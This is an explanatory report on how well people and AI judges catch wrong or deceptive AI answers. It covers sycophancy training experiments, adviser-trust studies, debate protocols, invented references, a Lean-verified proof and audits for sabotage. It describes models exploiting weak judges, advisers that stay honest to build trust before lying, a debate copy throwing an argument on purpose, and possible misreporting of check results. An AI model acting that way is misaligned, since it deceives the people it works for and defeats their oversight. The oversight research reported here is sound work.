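In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing, where $s$ was the evaluator's suggestibility and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The model therefore earned more points by agreeing with a wrong answer whenever $s$ was above 1. The model also received a label showing how suggestible the evaluator was. In the final test, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

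On average, models trained without labels wrongly agreed with the user 47.9% of the time, compared with 21.6% for models trained with labels. Average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the extra text alone did not produce it. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it kept agreeing with users much as the original model had.

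In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on deliberately slanted answers to political questions, each labelled with its slant. When they then asked it for unbiased answers, an automated judge rated 64.8% as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, before any of this training, scored 82%, so the labels prevented less than half of the harm.

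Harris and colleagues present these experiments as a small proof of concept. The addition task was easier than real review because the researchers knew every correct answer and exactly how suggestible each evaluator was. For evaluators with $s$ below 1, honesty already earned more reward during training, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. Developers who use human raters can describe known weaknesses, such as a three-minute limit or a missing document, but not a kind of error that no one has noticed raters missing.

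### More accurate and harder to check

Training may leave users with fewer unnoticed errors even if it makes the remaining errors more convincing. A rough illustration combines the accuracy from the repaired experiment with the acceptance rates from the original experiment with the same type of reward. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong and reviewers accept 46.7% of those, so about 24% of all answers are unnoticed errors. After training, 28% are wrong and reviewers accept 70.2% of those, so the share falls to about 20%. But the number of errors reviewers catch falls much further, from 27 per 100 answers to 8. An organisation that judged its safety by how rarely reviewers found mistakes would therefore greatly overestimate its improvement.

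Nobody has measured those two sets of figures on the same model. The theory establishes that approval can diverge from truth when reviewers see too little, and the programming experiment and Google's accident are evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a weak judge. It is still a prediction that ordinary RLHF, with capable models and well-informed raters, makes errors harder for people to catch. Researchers could test this by repeating the human study on the repaired set-up and comparing how many wrong answers reviewers accept before and after training. They would need questions with known answers, and they would have to keep those answers out of the reward.

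## People judging AI answers: one adviser, both sides, and debate

Training on human approval may make a model's wrong answers more convincing, but people who consult the same model repeatedly get chances to notice that it is often wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people notice.

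### Learning whether to trust an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. For example, they had to decide which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. They got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again.

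The adviser argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

The first two experiments involved 123 and 128 undergraduates. They felt unsure about the fifth question, and the adviser's answer was correct about half the time. People in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while those in the second never did.

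In the third experiment, the researchers assigned 420 undergraduates at random to get this feedback or not. The fifth question was now the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Every adviser therefore argued for a false answer in the last conversation, including those that had been right four times in a row. About half the participants received a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and they are not included in the table.

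| People who switched to the adviser's fifth answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The truth bias that people show towards each other seems to extend to AI advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust started high and fell only when people learned of errors.

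Feedback from outside the conversation gave people an independent check, which protected them well against an adviser that was usually wrong. But it also made a lie from a previously honest adviser more believable. That adviser talked 67% of people out of a correct answer when they had seen proof of its record, compared with 38% when they had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but with roughly 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A model could therefore benefit from feedback if it is honest whenever someone will learn the truth and lies only when nobody will. Romance-baiting scammers similarly use small early payouts to build trust.

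People often resisted false claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. The third experiment gave some people no feedback. In the first four conversations, advisers who disagreed with these people persuaded them 81% of the time when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation, they trusted the always-wrong adviser as much as the always-right one. Even people who had received feedback on an always-wrong adviser could not tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

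The fourth experiment recruited 263 decision-makers online to compare AI advisers with human ones. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question, so the result does not show that AI is more persuasive than an expert.

### When the truth had an advantage

Listening carefully may not be enough to judge an AI's answer, because false answers can be nearly as persuasive as true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with someone and its past record could not distort the comparison. The adviser persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

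The truth's advantage depended on how sure people were of their first answer. The researchers estimated it at about one percentage point for someone 50% sure and 17 points for someone 90% sure. Reviewers usually want help with questions they are unsure about, where the truth had almost no advantage. Confidence was also a poor guide to who needed help, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it.

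The experiments may underestimate how well a capable deceiver would do, because the researchers chose the lies and some were hard to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, and models told to argue for day five gave up in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions no adviser ever gave up, and a deceiver free to choose would presumably prefer lies of that kind. On the other hand, nobody paid the participants for correct answers, and conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute. Reviewers with more at stake might be more careful.

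### Arguments for both answers

When an adviser argues for only one answer, the reviewer has to think of the objections. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether supplying those objections helps. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. All participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was right most of the time. Its initial answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

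People who read both arguments were swayed less. The odds they gave the model's answer roughly tripled after the conversation, while the other group's rose about fivefold. They were also right more often than the other group when the model was wrong. But overall accuracy (73% against 69%) did not differ significantly, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

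These findings are compatible because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A gain of 16 percentage points on those, with no change on the rest, would raise overall accuracy by four points, which could easily go undetected in a study of this size. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same gain would raise overall accuracy by less than one point. The finding about wrong answers is less certain than the overall result because the researchers had not planned that analysis.

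Some participants caught errors by getting the model to contradict itself. The researchers doubt that this would work against a competent deceiver, which would keep its story consistent.

In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read the model's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer.

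Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking the easiest ones makes the answer look more credible, just as the exam thief's real coffee receipt supports a false alibi.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer, and they also got 73% right. Comparing their answers with the model's could still help reviewers catch its errors. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, disagreement would flag 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Questions that are hard for people may be hard for the model too, which would lower the ratio. Even so, reviewers who want an independent second opinion would do better to ask someone who has not read the model's answer.

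Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. They measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest, at 40.9%, for people who saw points for and against the answer, and highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation.

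Their figures also show how often people rejected right and wrong answers. Treating each rejection as a flag gives these results:

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 1.2 |
| An argument that it is right | 42.0% | 26.0% | 1.6 |
| The model's written reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 1.8 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 1.4 |
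| Points for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 1.6 |

Seeing points for and against an answer led people to reject the most wrong answers, which matters most if accepting a lie does serious harm. But the researchers go too far when they call this the only type of explanation that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's reasoning judged just as accurately overall (60.4%) and rejected fewer right answers. The differences are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a lead of seven percentage points over no explanation could easily be chance.

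People's opinions of the explanations did not reflect the explanations' value. In 83% of responses, people who saw only an argument for the answer called it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached that answer, compared with 56.5% for people who saw R1's own reasoning. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not show how R1 had reached its answers.

### Debate before a weaker judge

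In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, a more elaborate way to supply both sides. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The models take turns to argue and reply, the judge picks a winner, and developers can train the models to win. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, making honesty the best strategy.

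Debate can also narrow a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long program that no judge has time to read. One model writes the program, and the other says one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a library of existing code. The remaining disagreement is about which version of the library is installed, and the judge can look that up.

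Early experiments used reading comprehension questions about a text that the debaters could see and the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from human judges in debates and sessions with a single adviser, and 161 (17%) were wrong. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was stronger. When judges of debates were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued poorly, mainly by choosing weak quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that many wrong verdicts also came from judges ending the debate too early.

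In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. The researchers read 24 debates that their best judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge's own faulty logic caused the error, often after the honest debater had raised the correct objection.

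### Human judges since 2025

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. In 448 sessions two advisers debated, and in another 448 a single adviser argued for an answer that was false about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clear among people with mainstream views (71.1% against 55.9%) but could have been chance among sceptics (69.0% against 64.3%).

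This comparison favours debate because the single adviser lied so often. According to the researchers' breakdown, people were right about 84% of the time when the single adviser was honest and 37% when it was not. If b is the share of claims on which it argues for the false answer, people's accuracy with a single adviser is

$$0.84(1-b) + 0.37b$$

which is higher than debate's 70% whenever b is below about 0.3. If only 5% of answers are lies, it is 82%.

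Debate still catches more lies. The next table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them deceptive. An answer counts as flagged when the judge decides against it. The rates are kept the same, although people would probably behave differently if lies were rare.

| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged, out of 50 | 19 | 35 |
| Honest outputs flagged, out of 950 | 153 | 284 |
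| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 11% |
| Lies among the outputs that pass | 31 of 828 (3.8%) | 15 of 681 (2.2%) |

Debate nearly doubles both the number of lies caught and the number of false alarms. Catching more lies justifies the extra false alarms only if reviewers check the flagged answers instead of discarding them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on unfamiliar science and technology topics, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = 0.028), while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

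The size of that gain is uncertain. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and a group that starts low by bad luck will tend to improve when its members reconsider. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. At those sizes, the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are not clearly different from each other, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy in debates than in the experiments with a single adviser. People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Combining several people's votes, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

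These studies measure how well judges decide, but the proposal was to use their decisions for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge rated the answers without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a trained critic argued against the answers, the judge stayed accurate, but unless the researchers restricted the competing models, the critic was liable to learn to exploit the judge instead.

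### Arguments too complicated to refute

The library example works because the honest debater can find the flaw. A dishonest debater can prevent this by breaking an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of which is false. The opponent may know that something is wrong without being able to say where. This *obfuscated arguments problem* arose without prompting in earlier experiments, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Judges who expect a good critic to point to a specific mistake will side with the dishonest debater when the opponent can't find one.

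In *Prover-estimator debate*, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither model can find the flaw, the prover can't show that any estimate is wrong, so it loses.

A rough example shows how this works. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability that all of them hold is

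$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the prover has not established its conclusion. It can't improve its position, because it does not know which steps deserve a higher probability than 99%.

An honest prover with 100 true steps can have the same difficulty, since it would have to show that steps rated 99% likely are certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover a win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion much. Someone defending a program could build a stable argument from many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test would not undermine the conclusion. When no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects true claims along with false ones.

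The proof shows that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, which the current version corrects. The result is mathematical and does not show that trained models would play this way or that people would judge the last subclaim correctly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes another protocol in which the opponent does not need to know which subclaim is false, but must understand the argument well enough to sample the subclaims the outcome depends on most. This resembles a random tax audit that is more likely to check the entries that could change the bill most.

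### Does debate escape plausibility?

Debate only partly solves the problem of deception built to look ordinary. A single reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, and this kind of deception gives them no reason to. In a debate, the opponent looks for problems even when the answer seems ordinary, and may know things the judge does not. The judge therefore has more to go on than the answer's appearance, which can raise the highest accuracy anyone could reach in telling lies from honest answers.

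But the opponent objects to true answers as well, because its job is to win. The judge therefore learns nothing from the mere existence of an objection and has to tell good objections from bad ones. If the dispute ends in a quotation, a calculation or a version number that the judge can check, the result does not depend on which side sounds right. But if it ends with two experts disagreeing about mirror life, the judge must again go by what seems plausible, now with a skilled persuader arguing each side.

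The results fit this distinction. Human judges did best in the reading experiments, where debaters could quote from a text, and worst on unfamiliar science, where they mostly had to weigh one explanation against another. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A judge's consistent biases are the most serious weakness, because training can teach a model to exploit them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate, argues that random mistakes, unlike systematic ones, should average out over training. It doesn't settle how much systematic error is acceptable. A stronger model may also find more of these errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success in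 all four fell as the supervised model grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

Debate also needs an opponent that tries to win. Many experiments use two copies of one model, which are likely to share blind spots. If that model were acting to get a particular lie accepted, the copy assigned to expose the lie could argue badly on purpose, and the judge would see what looked like an ordinary loss. None of the experiments with human judges described here tested this.

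Reviewers can get much of the benefit of debate without relying on its verdict. The two models can argue until they reach a specific fact they disagree on, and a person can then check that fact against a source neither model controls. In the library example, the person would look up the installed version on the production system, however convincing either model's account was.

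## Invented references and a machine-checked proof

Whether a cited paper exists is one of the easiest facts to check against a source the model does not control. Invented references still get into print because they look real and few people check them. In November 2026, by contrast, a mathematician released a correct proof that no reader could have judged, and other people confirmed it without reading it through.

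### Why invented references look right

A language model writes a reference like any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. If it can't recall a suitable paper, it is still likely to give an author who works in the field, a title that suits the topic, a real journal and a recent year. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* warns that even experts in a subject have difficulty spotting such references by eye. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training already favors likely text. A reader who asks whether a reference seems likely is applying much the same test.

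Knowing the field can even make a false reference harder to catch. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines references in computing education research, gives an example with a real title and the correct conference but entirely wrong authors. The people listed are all prominent in the field, so an expert would recognise their names.

According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that invented references from two older models always named real journals, but that 18% of them included a web link, compared with 5% of real references. An invented reference was therefore 3.6 times as likely as a real one to include a link. Looking for links was still a poor way to catch invented references, because 82% of them had none.

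Language models may also invent references most often on the topics readers know least about. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of the references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

Newer models still invent references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports on 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 generated about intensive care for brain injuries and strokes. Of these, 28% matched no publication, and another 27% had some other error.

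### How many reach print

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) that EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, accepted more than 100 papers with invented references in 2025. The conference's reviewers specialize in the kind of system that probably produced those references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

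The moderators don't set out to audit reference lists, and many reviewers probably skip them, so these figures don't show that experts examined the references and were fooled. Authors don't always check their references either. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal in which at least nine of the 31 references didn't exist or listed the wrong journal or authors.

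Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published an audit of references in medical papers as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that their software screened 2,471,758 papers published since January 2023. It checked the 97.1 million references that had an identification number from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and left out the other 23%. The software searched four databases for each doubtful title and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder.

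Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to NDTV, the number of invented references rose more than twelvefold, from about four to about 57 per 10,000 papers. This number grew faster than the share of affected papers because those papers contained more invented references on average. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

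The true number is probably much higher. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were really invented, but not how many inventions they missed. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so the 23% they left out may contain more than its share of inventions. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit with a study by Zhao and colleagues, who estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The two studies covered different collections of papers and used different methods, but a gap that large suggests that 4,046 is a minimum.

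The audit could not determine why people had cited papers that don't exist. The researchers mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake papers to academics.

### Doctors and invented findings

Models can also invent research findings. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, summarises a survey of 20 emergency medicine and trauma surgery doctors at four German hospitals. Each doctor read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims backed with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they rated and 23 of the 40 false ones.

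The doctors refused to act on 43% of the false abstracts and 23% of the true ones. If a refusal counts as a flag, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, but the survey is too small to rule out a ratio of 1. At these rates, if 5% of the abstracts that doctors read were false, false abstracts would still make up 3.8% of those they acted on.

The doctors' ratings suggest why they did so badly. They were readier to act on abstracts they rated as more accurate, more precise and better structured, but they rated the true and false abstracts similarly on all three. This was a survey about imagined decisions, and doctors with a real patient might look for the study before changing a treatment.

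### What looking up a reference can catch

Anyone can look for a cited paper in a library catalogue or database, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the title looks. The search can produce false alarms, because it can miss a real paper if the citation shortens the title or misspells a name, and many books and reports are not in the databases. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented. The confirmation process was cautious, so some of the others may have been invented too.

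In the audit by Topaz and his colleagues, about one reference in 24,000 was invented. If a search failed to find 1% of real references, it would raise about 240 false alarms for every invented one. The researchers therefore used AI to separate invented references from real ones with formatting differences.

Reviewers also have to decide what to do about references they can't assess. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* reports on 500 answers that five models gave to questions about orthodontics. Under a strict definition, 371 of the answers contained something invented. The number rose to 449 when every citation that couldn't be assessed also counted as invented.

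Checking only a few references, as a busy reviewer might, is often not enough. Suppose that two of a paper's 40 references are invented and a reviewer checks five at random. The chance that both inventions are among the 35 unchecked references is

$$\frac{35}{40} \times \frac{34}{39} \approx 0.76$$

so the reviewer finds at least one only 24% of the time. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to check 31 of the 40. With the paper that had 18 inventions among 30 references, checking five would expose at least one more than 99% of the time. Spot checks therefore catch authors who let a model write most of the list, but usually miss a single false reference that supports the paper's main claim. Software can search for all 40 in little time, and a person can then examine the ones it does not find.

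A working link does not show that a reference is real. In the mental health study, GPT-4o supplied a DOI, a permanent web identifier for a paper, with 33 of the invented references, and 21 of these DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A reviewer or program that only tested the links would have accepted those 21 references. Comparing each reference's title and authors with the linked page would have exposed them.

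A perfect match between a reference and a published paper shows only that the paper exists. The paper may not support the claim, or may contradict it, and someone has to read it to find out. Training a model on the approval of reviewers who only search for titles would remove invented references but leave real ones that are irrelevant.

A cited source can also exist and be false. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Thunström at the University of Gothenburg posted two fake studies of an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", on a preprint server. Kumar (2026) reports in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* that the major chatbots accepted the condition as real. A database search would only have confirmed that the studies existed. The researchers had deliberately filled them with warning signs, so in this case a sceptical reader would have been more likely to detect the deception.

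*LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes invented references spreading from published papers into bibliographic databases. A reviewer who searches one of these databases may find an entry for a paper that nobody wrote. The publisher's website is a better place to check, because a mistaken citation elsewhere can't add a paper to it.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, if ζ(s) = 0, then either s is a negative even number or its real part is ½.

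Anyone judging by plausibility had good reason to dismiss the announcement. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Another attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A reviewer who rejected every such claim unread would almost always be right, but would also have rejected the correct proof.

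Reading the proof was not a realistic alternative. Alpöge released no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Instead, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the *kernel* does this checking and accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. One unjustified step anywhere in the 17 million lines would make it reject the proof, however convincing the rest was.

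### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but defines "prime" so that every odd number counts. The statement is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader would think someone had proved the conjecture.

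A mismatch can also arise without any trick. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains how to interpret such code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard wrote that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the paper's main theorem was not stated in Lean. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a less general result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

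Reviewers also need to check a proof's assumptions. Lean accepts added axioms without proof, so an author could simply assume the theorem that the file is supposed to prove. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) introduces a public registry of checked proofs and lists added axioms among the "cheats" to look for. Tao notes that non-experts in Lean find these checks difficult.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Buzzard mentions in his post a past bug of the kind that could let Lean accept a false proof. A model trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts could earn reward by exploiting such a bug, as the programming model in the RLHF experiment earned reward by passing simple tests.

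The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the announcement, certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers and outside mathematicians had looked for each kind of failure:

| What could have gone wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement does not express the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
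| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two independent programs compared its theorem with a new file containing only Mathlib's statement |
| The proof relies on extra assumptions | Mathematicians listed its axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones |
| A bug in the kernel lets a false step through | Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof |

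The statement was especially well protected. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude could not choose a wording that was easier to prove. They could still have supplied an altered copy of Mathlib in which the same words meant something else. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ruled this out by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official versions (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

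The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof with no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

Claude took part in checking its own work. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could in principle have misreported the results to get the proof accepted. But Rubinstein published his scripts, and anyone can run the same checkers without Claude. Dozens of people had also compiled the code, and a false report would have conflicted with what they found.

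Rubinstein's checks also found no errors in a version of the code shortened to 76,000 lines. None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. His 265-page draft guide reduces the proof to 13 further claims and does not fully prove any of them. Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof than they needed to confirm it.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Outside formal mathematics, reviewers often compare a model's answer with an expert's. This is an independent check only if the expert's answer is right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day or less. Each answer was easy to verify and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems with web search.

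The model's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems. The physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case the model's answer matched the corrected one. If the researchers had trusted the answer key, they would have marked correct answers wrong and left the physicists' errors in place.

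Two people who work separately are unlikely to reach the same wrong number if it is hard to guess, so agreement suggests that both are right. When a strong model disagrees with an expert, reviewers should recheck both answers, because the disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong.

Agreement between a model and an expert is weaker evidence if their calculations were not independent. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a model and an expert could share a mistake. The second look would not have revealed shared mistakes, because it was prompted by disagreements.

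### Claims that allow no such check

References, proofs and calculations are unusual because a reviewer can already settle them by a method that doesn't depend on how convincing they sound. Some factual claims can be settled this way too if the right records exist, as when an investigator compares a trial's spreadsheet with the hospital's files. Chandra and colleagues point out that even in physics, a calculation with a verifiable answer comes only late in the work. People must first choose a theory and a question worth asking, and no program can confirm that the question is interesting.

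Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, and often not even then. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the right forecast. Reviewers can judge only a series of forecasts. Suppose that events the model rates at 70% actually happen 60% of the time. Reviewers need about 140 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing this, if they accept a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an accurate forecaster. A good record can also make a later lie more believable, as it did with the AI advisers.

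Advice is even harder to check. A patient who has a recommended operation never learns what would have happened without it, and a randomised trial can show only which treatment works better on average. Whether the advice was good also depends on how much pain or risk the patient was willing to accept.

Reviewers can still check parts of the advice by looking up the trial it cites, reading whether the operation helped and recalculating the risk. Even if those parts are all correct, a deceptive adviser can mislead through the judgement that connects them.

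## Audits that look inside a model with a hidden aim

When no outside record can settle a claim, reviewers can still examine the model that made it. Reading its work more closely may not be enough. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full research records were little better than chance at telling sabotaged AI safety research from honest research. Their AUROC was 0.59, meaning that a randomly chosen sabotaged case looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

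A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and recalculates them layer by layer before it produces each word. Developers can record these numbers, which may differ between a lie and an honest statement even when the words are identical. For example, if a model replies "I do not know the answer" both to a question it can answer and to one it can't, the activations may show which question it could answer.

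*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models. In one set of questions about dangerous subjects, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave exactly that reply 190 times, and 78 of the replies were lies. The researchers measured how a model's activations differ between questions it can answer and questions nobody can, when the same scripted denial follows each. This difference separated the lies from the identical honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

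### Four teams and a planted aim

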